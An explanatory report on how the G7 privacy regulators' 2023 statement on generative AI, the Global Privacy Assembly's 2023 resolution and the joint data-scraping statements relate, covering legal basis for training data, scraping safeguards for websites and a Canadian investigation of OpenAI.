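# The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable and the Global Privacy Assembly's resolutions on generative AI

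## The privacy regulators' forums and the force of their texts

In 2023 privacy regulators from around the world issued three joint texts that bear on generative AI, software trained on very large collections of existing examples to produce text, images or other material. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) (the G7 statement) came out of a meeting in Tokyo on 21 June. On 24 August twelve regulators published a joint statement (the scraping statement) on data scraping, the automated copying of information from websites. On 20 October the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA), a worldwide association of privacy regulators, adopted its Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems (the 2023 resolution).

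The three groups of regulators overlap less than the close dates of their texts might suggest. Of the twelve regulators that signed the scraping statement, only those of Canada and the United Kingdom also belong to the G7 group. None of the three texts is a law. The force of each depends on who adopted it, by what procedure, and on the national laws behind it.

### Personal data and the authorities that protect it

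Personal data means information about an identifiable person. If a woman in Lyon advertises an old bicycle on a classifieds website and gives her name and phone number, both are personal data. Under the European Union's data protection law, the website needs a legal basis for storing them, which is a ground in law that permits a use of personal data. The basis is easy to find here because she has a contract with the site, and the site cannot run her advertisement without a way to reach her.

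Now suppose that a software company copies the page, along with millions of others, to train a chatbot. The company has no contract with her, so it needs a legal basis of its own, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that her rights do not outweigh. Although anyone can read the advertisement, most privacy laws still protect publicly accessible personal data, meaning information about identifiable people that anyone can view online. In a 2025 resolution on AI training, the GPA likewise held that public availability does not automatically supply a lawful basis, according to *GPA 2025* (2025), an analysis of that year's meeting by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

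If the woman objects, she can complain to the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the French data protection authority. A data protection authority (DPA) is a public regulator that applies privacy or data protection law in its jurisdiction. The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) sets a stricter test for membership in its *Rules and Procedures* (2024). A member must be a public entity created by a legal instrument, and supervising privacy law must be one of its main tasks. That law must be compatible with the principal international instruments on the subject. The authority also needs adequate independence and legal powers. Public bodies that deal with privacy but fail the test can attend as observers. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, for example, is on the GPA's observer list.

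### The G7 roundtable

The G7 roundtable is the yearly meeting of the privacy regulators of the European Union and the seven G7 countries: the United States, Japan, Canada, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. It dates from 2021, and the BfDI's *G7-Roundtable*, a page by Germany's federal regulator, traces it to a programme called Data Free Flow with Trust, which began with a 2019 speech by Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe. The programme aims to let data cross borders easily while people can still trust that it is safe. Schlegel, a German official, noted in *G7 DPAs define priorities for the coming year* that the roundtable adopted a separate paper on AI for the first time in Tokyo in 2023.

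The chair rotates with the G7 presidency. Britain's regulator hosted the first meeting online in September 2021, and the German, Japanese, Italian, Canadian and French regulators followed. The United States takes over in 2027.

Nine bodies take part, by the German regulator's list:

- the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada
- the CNIL in France
- the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) in Germany
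- the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali in Italy
- the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) in Japan
- the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in the United Kingdom
- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the United States
- the chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)
- the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)

The European Union has two seats at the G7 Roundtable. The EDPB is a board of the EU countries' DPAs, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions and advises them on data protection. Both attended the 2024 meeting in Rome, according to the EDPS's *G7 Roundtable 2024* (2024).

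The American membership is slightly less clear. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Membership and outcomes* lists a second American body, the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties, as attending alongside the FTC. The German list and the one in the CNIL's *Membership and outcomes* (2026) omit it. It seems safest to count the FTC as the member and the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties as an attendee in the Canadian year.

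The roundtable has deliberately modest aims. The CNIL's *G7 2026* (2026) lists them as exchanging information, letting the heads of the authorities discuss strategy, and seeking common positions "as far as possible". Between the yearly meetings, separate working groups deal with emerging technologies (including AI), enforcement cooperation, and cross-border data flows. The members also agree an action plan for the year ahead, and adopted the 2026 plan at an extra online meeting in December 2025.

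The roundtable is separate from the G7 itself. The governments' digital ministers hold their own meetings and issue their own declarations, which the regulators "welcome" in their own texts, including the G7 statement. A roundtable text therefore gives the regulators' view and does not commit the seven governments.

### The Global Privacy Assembly

The GPA is much older and much larger than the G7 Roundtable. It first met in 1979 and, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Bermuda, was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners until 2019. It has routinely adopted resolutions since 2003.

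Counts of the Global Privacy Assembly's membership differ. In November 2023 the CNIL's *45th Global Privacy Assembly* (2023) counted more than 80 countries. For September 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum counted over 140 authorities from more than 90 countries, while the Assembly's *Participation in the Assembly* gives more than 130 authorities, and a late 2026 notice, the University of Ottawa's *Teresa Scassa to help shape the future of global privacy*, gives 130. This is partly because some sources count countries and others count authorities, and some countries have several member authorities. The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Accredited Members*, a list from 2018, shows Australia with a federal regulator and regulators for New South Wales, Victoria and the Northern Territory. The total also changes from year to year. The Assembly's *Accreditation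 Resolution* (2025) admitted authorities from Singapore, Jamaica, Ecuador and Saudi Arabia. The September 2025 figure of over 140 authorities is the most precise count, because it has a date and separates authorities from countries.

At its yearly meeting, the Global Privacy Assembly makes its decisions in a closed session that only members and observers may attend. Nearly 200 people attended the closed session each day at the 2025 meeting in Seoul, compared with about 800 at the open conference before it, according to the January issue of the Assembly's *Newsletter* (2026). An executive committee runs the Assembly between sessions. The closed session elects five of the committee's members and chooses the chair from among them. The other two seats go to the authorities that hosted the last meeting and will host the next one. The Philippine regulator provides the secretariat.

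A member authority or a working group can sponsor a resolution. The sponsor needs at least four co-sponsors, from different regions and legal traditions where possible, and must submit the draft at least eight weeks ahead so that other members can propose amendments. The 2025 resolution on AI training had 15 co-sponsors in addition to its Australian sponsor, but the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on the GPA Rules & Procedures* (2024) lists only three: Canada, Bulgaria and the United Kingdom.

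The closed session then tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it votes, and a majority of the votes cast is enough to adopt the text. Each country has one vote however many authorities it sends, and members that belong to international organisations have none unless the assembly granted them one on admission. Members can also abstain. Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so a resolution with 40 votes in favour, 30 against and 50 abstentions would pass with the support of a third of the voters in the room. In practice, votes are not nearly that divided. The Future of Privacy Forum found only one abstention, by the FTC, in the public record of the three resolutions of 2025.

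Much of the preparation happens in voluntary working groups, which take their mandate from the closed session. Two of them matter for generative AI. The Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence (AIWG) shares knowledge and good practice among the members. The International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group (IEWG) works on applying the law to companies, and all twelve authorities behind the scraping statement belonged to it.

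### What each kind of text commits its authors to

A statement of the G7 roundtable is not legally binding, but it puts a small number of powerful regulators on record. Nine bodies can negotiate the wording line by line, so a company that operates in all their jurisdictions can expect each of them to stand by the result, at least in general terms.

A GPA resolution has far broader backing but constrains each member less. It is the position of the assembly as a whole, and a majority can adopt it over objections, which the final text records if the dissenting member asks. Adoption has few automatic consequences. The sponsor must provide a contact point to answer questions for a year. The rules encourage members to report what they have done at home in response, but do not oblige them to. The rules provide for penalties against members that fail to pay their fees, but not against those that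 ignore a resolution.

A joint statement by some members of the GPA commits only the authorities that sign it, even when they all come from a GPA working group, as the signatories of the scraping statement did. When the executive committee wants the GPA itself to speak on an urgent issue between sessions, all members receive the draft and have a final 14 days to abstain or opt out. If more than 10 per cent do so, the text cannot go out as a GPA statement, but those who still want it may publish it on their own initiative, without the GPA's marking. The scraping statement's twelve signatures, out of well over a hundred possible ones, therefore do not show whether the other members agree with it.

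None of these texts creates law, because the bodies that write them have no power to legislate. Parliaments and the EU's legislature pass the privacy laws that give the regulators their powers. The GPA has no legal status, and under its rules there is "no compelling need" to give it any in the short term.

The laws that the texts restate are binding, however. The company that copied the bicycle advertisement can disregard a GPA resolution without breaking any rule, but if it had no legal basis for the copying, it broke EU data protection law, and the CNIL can investigate and fine it on that ground alone. The joint text gives companies notice of how a group of regulators interprets laws they already enforce, although a court may interpret those laws differently. It also makes it harder for a company to plead later that nobody had thought the laws applied to AI.

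The notice also has more legal force in some places than in others. EU law requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, so the notice's sentence about legal basis, which French and American regulators both support, describes an existing duty in France. It is closer to an aspiration in the United States, which has no general federal statute of that kind and where the FTC relies mostly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

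### Shared members and shared offices

Nearly every body at the G7 roundtable also has a place in the GPA, and several have held office or led work there.

| G7 roundtable body | Place in the GPA |
|---|---|
| Canada: Privacy Commissioner | Member; chair since September 2025 |
| France: CNIL | Member; chairs the Digital Education Working Group |
| Germany: BfDI | Member; co-sponsor of a 2020 resolution on joint statements |
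| Italy: Garante | Member |
| Japan: PPC | Member |
| United Kingdom: ICO | Member; chair in 2020 |
| United States: FTC | Member; abstained in 2025 |
| European Union: EDPB | Supported the 2026 conference; the French, German and Italian members also sit on this board |
| European Union: EDPS | Member; proposed the 2023 resolution |

G7 regulators helped write the Global Privacy Assembly's procedures as well as its policy. The assembly's rule on statements between sessions goes back to the *Adopted Resolution on Joint Statements on Emerging Global Issues* (2020), which the ICO and Australia's regulator sponsored. Canada, France and Germany were among the co-sponsors.

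Some participants in the roundtable's June 2026 meeting in Paris represented more than one body. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, attended as the head of a G7 authority, and the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2026) also lists him as representing the GPA as its chair. The FTC represented both the United States and the Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN), through which regulators help one another enforce privacy law across borders. GPEN organises "sweeps", in which many authorities check the same kind of website or app at about the same time. The latest one, on children's privacy, followed up a similar exercise a decade earlier, as Guernsey Press reported in *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026). Singapore's regulator represented a forum of Asia-Pacific authorities, and Mauritius's regulator represented the French-speaking authorities.

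This arrangement lets news and drafts travel quickly between forums, but it does not let one forum commit another. Under the GPA's rules, the chair may represent the assembly elsewhere and report back, but only the closed session can adopt a resolution, and Canada has one vote there, like every other member. Belonging to both forums also does not guarantee that a member will support the positions of both. The FTC, for example, sits in both but declined to support what the GPA adopted in 2025.

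The GPA elected Dufresne as chair only in September 2025, so Dufresne's double role cannot explain anything about 2023 either. For the earlier texts, the relevant link between the two forums was the European Union's seats. The EDPS, one of the roundtable's nine members, proposed the 2023 resolution to the GPA, and the CNIL helped draft it.

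## How the October 2023 resolution used the G7 statement

The 2023 resolution is about three times as long as the G7 statement and goes further on several points, but some phrases are identical in both.

### The G7 statement

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities adopted the statement at their Tokyo roundtable, alongside a communiqué and an action plan. They argue in it that current law applies to generative AI, even though many countries are still writing AI-specific laws. FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter made the same point at a symposium in Tokyo the next day, saying that "AI is not a law-free zone," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023).

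The authorities then list eight areas of concern:

- legal authority for using personal data, especially children's, in training data, in people's exchanges with an AI tool, and in what the tool generates
- security against attacks that extract personal data from a model or get around its privacy protections
- checks that the personal information a tool generates is accurate, complete and up to date, and has no discriminatory or unlawful effects
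- transparency about how a tool works, especially when it helps to make decisions about people
- technical documentation that shows whether a tool complies with privacy law
- ways for people to see, correct and erase their data, and to refuse significant decisions that a machine makes alone
- accountability along the supply chain, especially when one company builds its model on top of another's
- limits on collection, so that companies gather only the personal data a task requires

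These are concerns and not yet rules. The authorities are firmer about privacy by design, the practice of building privacy protections into a product from the start. They want developers and providers to do this for every new generative AI product and to record their choices in a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's privacy. Developers should also make it possible for their customers to obey the law. For example, a shop with a chatbot on its website can only delete a shopper's data on request if the chatbot's developer has given it a way to do so.

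The authorities recall Italy's temporary suspension of OpenAI's ChatGPT and advise technology companies to pay close attention to the law and to talk to regulators. They end by promising that two of the roundtable's working groups will continue to study generative AI and that the authorities "will contribute to discussions on generative AI held in other international fora". They do not name the GPA, but its yearly meeting was four months away.

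### The 2023 resolution

The Global Privacy Assembly adopted its *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* in Bermuda on 20 October 2023, along with six other resolutions. The resolution addresses companies that develop generative AI, put it on the market or deploy it. It sets out nine principles, each of which has some precedent in the G7 statement.

| Principle | Main demand on companies | Closest passage in the G7 statement |
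|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Have a legal basis for using personal data, even if the data is publicly accessible | Legal authority |
| Purpose specification and use limitation | Use personal data only for specific, legitimate purposes and in ways people would reasonably expect | A brief mention in a list of general principles |
| Data minimisation | Use only the personal data that the purpose requires | Limits on collection |
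| Accuracy | Use reliable and representative data, and filter out false or misleading material | Accuracy of generated information |
| Transparency | Explain how, when and why training involves personal data | Transparency |
| Security | Protect the system against attack and misuse | Security |
| Privacy by design and default | Assess privacy risks at every stage of a system's life | Privacy by design |
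| Rights of data subjects | Let people see, correct and erase their data and refuse significant automated decisions | Individual rights |
| Accountability | Be able to demonstrate compliance to regulators | Accountability and technical documentation |

The resolution ends with ten commitments and requests. GPA members commit to enforcing privacy law on generative AI, collaborating on the subject, and sharing news of risks in their countries through the AIWG. The assembly calls on them to coordinate enforcement and encourages them to raise awareness of the risks and the law. It will also monitor new risks and aim to advise on legislation. It calls on companies to recognise privacy as a fundamental human right and encourages them to train their staff.

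The final item commits the assembly to very little. The assembly will "consider presenting" an interim report on the AIWG's work at its 2024 meeting, and will consider further documents or resolutions for 2025.

### Citation, wording and sponsors

The clearest link between the two texts is a citation in the resolution's preamble, where the GPA welcomes the G7 statement by name and date and notes that it draws attention to key areas of risk. The resolution's only footnote gives the statement's web address.

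The wording is also very close in places:

| Subject | G7 statement | 2023 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Applies "even as different jurisdictions continue to develop AI-specific laws and policies" | Applies "even as different jurisdictions continue to develop AI-specific laws and policies" |
| Attacks on models | Attackers may "extract or reproduce personal information originally processed in the datasets" | Attackers may "extract and reproduce personal data included in the datasets" |
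| Contact with regulators | "can contribute to the responsible design, development and deployment" | "can contribute to the responsible design, development and deployment" |
| Kind of cooperation needed | "from an ethical, legal, social, and technical perspective" | "from an ethical, legal, social, and technical perspective" |

The passage about attacks concerns model inversion, in which someone queries or analyses a finished model to recover its training data. This is a fairly specialised concern for a short statement by regulators, so its appearance in both texts in almost the same words is unlikely to be a coincidence. The phrase about four perspectives also appears in the action plan that the roundtable adopted in Tokyo, according to Biometric Update, which suggests that it was already a stock phrase among the G7 regulators. The GPA uses the phrase in the resolution's commitments and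 versions of it in two other places.

The lists of supporters also overlap. The EDPS sponsored the resolution, and 19 bodies co-sponsored it. Six of the co-sponsors belong to the G7 roundtable: the German, French, Italian, British, Canadian and Japanese authorities. The other 13 include national authorities from Argentina, Israel, Mexico, Morocco, South Korea, Switzerland and Uruguay, regional bodies such as Ontario's regulator, and the Council of Europe.

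The FTC is not on the list of sponsors. Sponsorship is voluntary, so this does not show that the FTC opposed the resolution. A difference between the texts may partly explain its absence, though this is only a guess. The G7 statement lists legal authority as an area of concern, while the GPA resolution makes it a requirement, which fits American law less well.

### Legal basis in the two texts

The GPA adapted the G7 text in its clause on legal basis. Suppose again that a chatbot's training data includes the bicycle advertisement from the woman in Lyon. The G7 authorities raise the question of legal authority at three points: when a company trains, validates or tests a model on a dataset that contains her phone number, when somebody types her name into the chatbot, and when the chatbot generates an answer about her. The GPA keeps these points in the same order and adds the collection of the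 data before them.

Copying a website and training a model on the copy are separate acts, and a company may have a good argument for only one of them. Under the GPA's wording, it needs to justify both. A careful reader could perhaps reach the same conclusion from the G7 statement, since the authorities also list limits on collection among their concerns, but the GPA's wording is much clearer.

The GPA also requires a legal basis "even when personal data is publicly accessible". The G7 statement does not mention publicly accessible data, although twelve authorities had addressed it in their August statement on scraping.

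Other changes weaken or narrow the clause. Companies must identify the legal basis at each of the four points only "where required under relevant legislation", which makes the text easier to accept in countries whose laws work differently. The clause also omits the G7 authorities' special concern for children's data, though the GPA mentions children in the preamble and in the principle on people's rights.

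The resolution also replaces "legal authority" with "legal basis" and, in most places, "personal information" with "personal data". These are the terms used in EU law, as one might expect in a text that an EU body proposed.

### What else the GPA added

The G7 statement covers purpose limitation in a few words, as one item in a list of general principles, while the GPA resolution gives it a full section. Under that section, companies must not use personal data in ways that are incompatible with their stated purposes or that go beyond what people would reasonably expect. They also must not build or deploy a system whose use is illegal or that has considerable potential to lead to unfair, unethical or discriminatory treatment.

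Several of the resolution's additions concern what developers do before they release a system. They must establish that the system is legal and safe. They may train it on personal data only if its purpose requires this, and only after a privacy impact assessment. They must do another assessment after any major change to the system's functions. The GPA gives the example of systems that once accepted only one kind of input (text, images or sound) and can now take several.

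The GPA also asks companies to document where each dataset came from, what legal authority and licences cover it, and how they filtered or changed it. It says they should let external auditors examine how a model works and test its output for mistakes and bias. The G7 authorities had asked for technical documentation, but they did not specify these details or ask for outside audits.

On accuracy, the GPA names hallucinations, the false statements that a model can generate even when its training data is good, and tells developers not to make unsupported or premature claims about their systems' accuracy. On security, it adds indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that an AI system will read. It also asks companies to reduce the risk that people will use their systems for deepfakes or phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords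 and other sensitive information).

In a less expected addition, the GPA wants companies to set computing targets that reduce energy consumption, partly by using less data. This gives data minimisation an environmental purpose as well as a privacy one.

The G7 authorities ask for "openness and explainability", but the GPA asks only for openness, although it does want companies to document how their models work. The GPA also broadens the right to refuse automated decisions. The G7 authorities limit this right to "solely automated decisions with significant effects", and the GPA leaves out "solely".

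### How far the roundtable shaped the resolution

The two texts share wording, so either one drew on the other or both drew on a common source. The wording does not show which, and there are several possible common sources.

The GPA had already adopted the *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels in October 2018, when it was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners. The declaration lists the CNIL, the EDPS and Italy's Garante as its authors. According to *Data Protection Authorities Endorse Guidelines on AI*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, fifteen other bodies co-sponsored it. The British, German and Canadian regulators were among them. Most of the authorities at the roundtable had therefore agreed on a text about AI five years before the Tokyo meeting.

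The Digital Watch Observatory's *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) summarises the declaration's six principles as respect for human rights, accountability and vigilance, transparency, ethics by design, empowerment, and bias mitigation. The GPA cites the declaration's "ethics by design" approach in the 2023 resolution. The declaration can explain why the resolution covers transparency, accountability and design, and it may explain why the G7 statement does too. It is a much less likely source for the specific points about generative AI, such as the division of legal authority between training data, user interactions and outputs.

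EU law is another common source. Germany's federal regulator said in its activity report for 2023 that the resolution shows how to apply the principles found in EU data protection law to generative AI. Regulators who work with those principles every day would probably have arrived at a similar list without the roundtable, but they would not have written the same sentences.

The same regulators also discussed generative AI in the International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology, known as the Berlin Group. According to the BfDI's *Joint statement of the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection* (2023), the group met in Rome on 6 and 7 June 2023, where the Garante told it about its action against ChatGPT and the group chose generative AI as a new topic. The group had only decided to work on the subject at that stage, so the meeting is better evidence of a shared interest than of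 a shared draft.

The same people may have worked on both texts, and this explanation is the hardest to separate from the roundtable's influence. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the AIWG's report of July that year, records the group's decision to draft a resolution. The CNIL and the EDPS co-chaired the group. The report does not mention the G7 statement, but it explains the decision by citing the "increasing adoption across various domains" of generative AI and the "widespread proliferation" of its uses around the world. Both phrases are in the G7 statement.

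The dates do not rule out that some of the shared wording started in the AIWG and reached the G7 statement from there. The AIWG met on 2 May and 7 July, before and after the Tokyo meeting, and its report gives no date for the decision. (The report puts the July meeting in 2022, which must be a misprint, since its list covers meetings held after the October 2022 assembly.)

The AIWG's membership also explains much of the overlap in sponsors. Seventeen of the resolution's 20 sponsors and co-sponsors belonged to the group, and another, the Council of Europe, was an observer. But the G7 regulators in the group were more likely than other members to sponsor the resolution. Eight of the group's 40 members, including its two chairs, also took part in the roundtable, and seven of those eight sponsored or co-sponsored the resolution, compared with 10 of the other 32. The G7 regulators may have had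 more staff available, but the difference is large enough to suggest that they had a particular stake in the text.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) writes in its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) that it initiated the resolution "building on previous work" at the G7 roundtable. This is strong evidence that the resolution drew on the roundtable's work, because the EDPS took part in both forums and led the work on the resolution. It had reason to stress its own leadership, but no reason to exaggerate how much it relied on the roundtable.

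The other accounts are consistent with this but add less. The German regulator reports that its staff contributed to both texts, and describes them one after the other without claiming that one led to the other. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada chaired the roundtable's working group on emerging technologies, according to its *G7 data protection and privacy authorities issue a joint statement* (2023), so it could easily have drawn attention to a link. But its October announcement, *Annual meeting of global authorities puts spotlight on privacy protection* (2023), mentions only that it co-sponsored the resolution.

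According to the host's report (Global Privacy Assembly, 2025), Yuji Asai, a commissioner of Japan's PPC, reported to the closed session in Bermuda on behalf of the G7 group on 18 October. That was two days before the resolutions came up, probably too late to affect the draft.

The roundtable's work was thus a starting point for the resolution, but the evidence does not show that it decided what the GPA would adopt. Some of the additions seem to have come from the resolution's sponsor, the EDPS. At the symposium in Tokyo on 22 June, the day after the roundtable adopted its statement, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, named purpose limitation as one of his chief concerns about generative AI and warned that language models hallucinate. The G7 statement refers to purpose limitation only in passing and does not mention hallucinations by name. The resolution that the EDPS brought to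 the GPA four months later clearly addresses both.

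## The data scraping statement and its link to generative AI

The 2023 resolution states that AI developers need a legal basis for training data even when they take it from public web pages. Two months earlier, on 24 August 2023, twelve authorities had issued a statement on data scraping that told websites to stop outsiders from copying such pages. The statement came from members of the GPA's enforcement working group (IEWG) and was not a G7 text.

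### Hosts, scrapers and developers

Copying counts as scraping only when a program does it. A program that opens every advertisement on a classifieds website and saves all the names and phone numbers is scraping, but a person who writes down a number from the site is not.

Up to three parties are involved when scraped data ends up in an AI model:

- The host runs the website where the information appears.
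- The scraper copies the information.
- The developer trains a model on the copy.

One company can have several of these roles. In the bicycle advertisement example, the classifieds website was the host, and the software company was both scraper and developer.

Each role carries its own legal duties. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), open for comment until 30 October 2026, explains how EU law assigns these roles. If a developer hires a scraper and gives it documented instructions about what to collect, the developer is generally responsible for the scraping. If the developer obtains a dataset that someone else has already scraped, each party is in principle responsible for its own part. If they plan the scraping and the model together, they may share responsibility for both.

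### Who wrote the August 2023 statement

Work on the data scraping statement began before ChatGPT was released. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2023), Hong Kong's regulator chaired a session in May 2021 about the scraping of data from Facebook. Australia's regulator led another in June on scraping in general, where members compared their laws and their closed cases. A subgroup then formed to work on a joint response. The Australian and Canadian regulators circulated the final draft in July 2023.

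The signatories were the regulators of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Colombia, Hong Kong, Jersey, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Only Canada and the United Kingdom belong to the G7 roundtable, and none of the twelve is from an EU country. About a third of the IEWG's 35 full members at the time signed.

WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, pointed out that the FTC had not signed the statement. It suggested that the likely reason was the First Amendment, whose protection of free speech has led recent US state privacy laws to exclude most publicly available information. This is plausible, but it can't explain why the French, German, Italian and Japanese regulators did not sign either.

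### What the authorities asked of hosts

The statement, available in full as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023), is mainly a message to social media companies and other hosts. The authorities sent it directly to six companies:

- Alphabet, which owns YouTube
- ByteDance, which owns TikTok
- Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads
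- Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn
- Sina, which owns Weibo
- X Corp., which owns X, formerly Twitter

The authorities invited the companies to show within one month how they met the statement's expectations, and warned that they might publish the replies.

The authorities point out that most countries' privacy laws still protect personal information after it becomes publicly accessible. Scrapers and the sites that host the information must both obey those laws, which require hosts to protect it from unlawful scraping. The authorities say mass scraping can therefore be a data breach "in many jurisdictions", which the host must report as it would a break-in to its systems.

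No single safeguard is enough, so the data scraping statement recommends a combination that is proportionate to the sensitivity of the information. Website operators should put specific staff in charge of dealing with scraping. They should limit how many profiles one account can view per hour or day, and watch for new accounts that look up other users unusually fast. They should detect bots, for example with CAPTCHAs (tests that try to tell people from programs), and block their IP addresses. When they find a scraper, they should take legal action, such as demanding that the scraper stop and delete the data.

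The authorities present these measures as advice but note that many are explicit legal requirements in some countries. They also advise users to think about what they post, since deleting a post does not remove the copies that scrapers have already made.

### The missing subject of AI training

The August statement does not mention AI training. It lists cyberattacks, identity fraud, surveillance, political intelligence gathering and spam as the main risks of scraping. Its closest reference to AI is a mention of facial recognition databases. The long drafting process may partly explain the omission, but the IEWG knew about generative AI, because it had held a closed session on TikTok and ChatGPT in May 2023.

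The statement's general rule that scrapers must obey privacy law still applies to developers that scrape websites. But the authorities give developers no guidance on how to comply and do not discuss developers that get their data in other ways.

In its 2023 resolution, the Global Privacy Assembly linked data scraping to generative AI, expressing concern about "the indiscriminate collection of personal data from publicly accessible areas and sources". It cited the G7 statement but not the scraping statement, which its own members had written. Seven of the twelve signatories of the scraping statement co-sponsored the resolution (Argentina, Canada, Hong Kong, Mexico, Morocco, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), so the sponsors must have known about the statement.

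The explanation may simply be timing. If the GPA's eight-week deadline for drafts already applied in 2023, the draft resolution was due within a day or two of the scraping statement's publication.

### The talks with companies

The Canadian regulator led the talks that followed, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2024). Several of the six companies took part in writing and in online meetings. A commercial scraping company and an industry group, the Mitigating Unauthorized Scraping Alliance (MUSA), approached the authorities on their own initiative.

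The authorities published the results on 28 October 2024 in the concluding scraping statement, which is available with its footnotes as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024). The regulators of Guernsey, Israel, Monaco and Spain had joined the original twelve, which made sixteen signatories. Spain's was the first from an EU country, and none of the four belongs to the G7 roundtable. (In its press release, *Global privacy authorities issue follow-up joint statement on data scraping* (2024), the Canadian regulator counted 16 authorities besides itself, but only 16 signed in total.)

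The companies said that they already used many of the recommended safeguards, and described others, such as random account addresses that a program cannot guess. They also said that scrapers now use AI to imitate human visitors, while hosts use AI to detect them. A scraper that copies only a little at a time can look just like an ordinary user. The authorities accepted that no safeguard stops all scraping, but concluded that a changing combination of safeguards works well against mass scraping.

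This conclusion relies heavily on what the companies chose to tell the authorities, who do not report testing any of the safeguards. The authorities also thank the companies for making it possible to avoid "formal, resource-intensive enforcement action". The talks are good evidence of what large hosts find difficult, but weaker evidence of how well they protect their users.

The companies also said that they sometimes let others collect data in bulk for commercial reasons. They typically require the other party by contract to obey the law, but find it hard to check how that party uses the data. The authorities replied that a contract cannot by itself make scraping lawful. The company also needs a lawful basis for giving access, must be open about what it allows, and must obtain consent where the law requires it. The contract should limit what data the other party may take and for what purposes,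 and the company should monitor and enforce those limits.

### How the concluding statement brings in generative AI

In the talks, the authorities asked the companies about their own scraping and their use of scraped data to train language models. They do not report the answers. They remind all organisations that privacy law applies when they train generative AI on scraped data or on data from their own platforms. They also call on these organisations to follow principles like those in the 2023 resolution, and a footnote cites the G7 statement as further guidance.

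With this footnote, the concluding statement is the first of these texts to refer to all three 2023 documents. *Global privacy regulators update guidance on protecting against unauthorized data scraping*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls AI a "clear focal point" of the statement. That is true of the statement as a whole, which also covers how scrapers and hosts can use AI, but the section on training takes up only two of its 35 paragraphs. The authorities mostly refer developers to existing rules written by others.

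### A platform that trains on its users' posts and licenses them

The texts are hardest to apply when one company both hosts data and develops AI. Suppose a Canadian gardening forum lets anyone read its members' posts. One member, who uses his real name, writes that he has gardened from a stool since his back operation. The forum trains a chatbot on the posts and also sells another company a licence to train a model on them. The example is set in Canada because its regulator, like Britain's, supported all four texts.

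The two scraping statements and the resolution divide the duties as follows:

| Text | The forum as host and seller | The forum as developer | The company that buys the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping statement, August 2023 | Protect the posts from unlawful scraping | No specific duties | Obey privacy law if it scrapes |
| 2023 resolution, October 2023 | No specific duties for a host that builds no AI | Have a legal basis for collecting the posts and for training on them, use them only for compatible purposes, and assess the privacy risks first | The same duties for its own model |
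| Concluding scraping statement, October 2024 | Have a lawful basis for giving access, be open about it, obtain consent where required, and limit and monitor the buyer's use | Obey privacy law and any AI law, and follow principles like those in the 2023 resolution | The same duties as the forum has as a developer |

Under the August 2023 statement alone, the forum's operators could believe they had met their obligations by blocking every outside scraper. The resolution covers the chatbot, and the concluding statement covers the sale. The buyer also needs its own legal basis, so it cannot rely on the forum's assurances alone.

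A Canadian investigation shows how regulators might apply the law to such a case. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes how the federal regulator and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta examined the training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models behind ChatGPT. They found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information from both public websites and licensed sources, so a licence did not solve the problem for the buyer. Arguing that its posts were public would not help the forum either, because in three of the four laws the exception to consent for "publicly available" information is narrower than the everyday meaning of the words.

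OpenAI had also trained its models on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which is closer to what the forum does with its own members' data. The regulators accepted this as a proportionate way to improve the models, but all except Quebec's, which applied different rules, found that OpenAI should have asked for express consent. Gardening posts that anyone can read are less private than conversations with a chatbot, so the forum might have a better case. But the member's back operation is health information, and he probably did not expect to help train a chatbot by mentioning it.

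The regulators based their view of people's expectations partly on how new and poorly understood model training was at the time. A developer could argue that people now expect it. That argument would be weaker for sensitive information, which generally requires people's express consent regardless of what they expect.

Europe has less guidance on this case. The European Data Protection Board leaves an organisation's use of its own data out of its draft guidelines on scraping, but notes that data protection law still applies. Ireland's regulator supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU. In its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on 4 December, it reported that several companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages after it objected. It did not rule out training on other data, and reminded users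 that they can opt out.

### Objections to the duties on hosts

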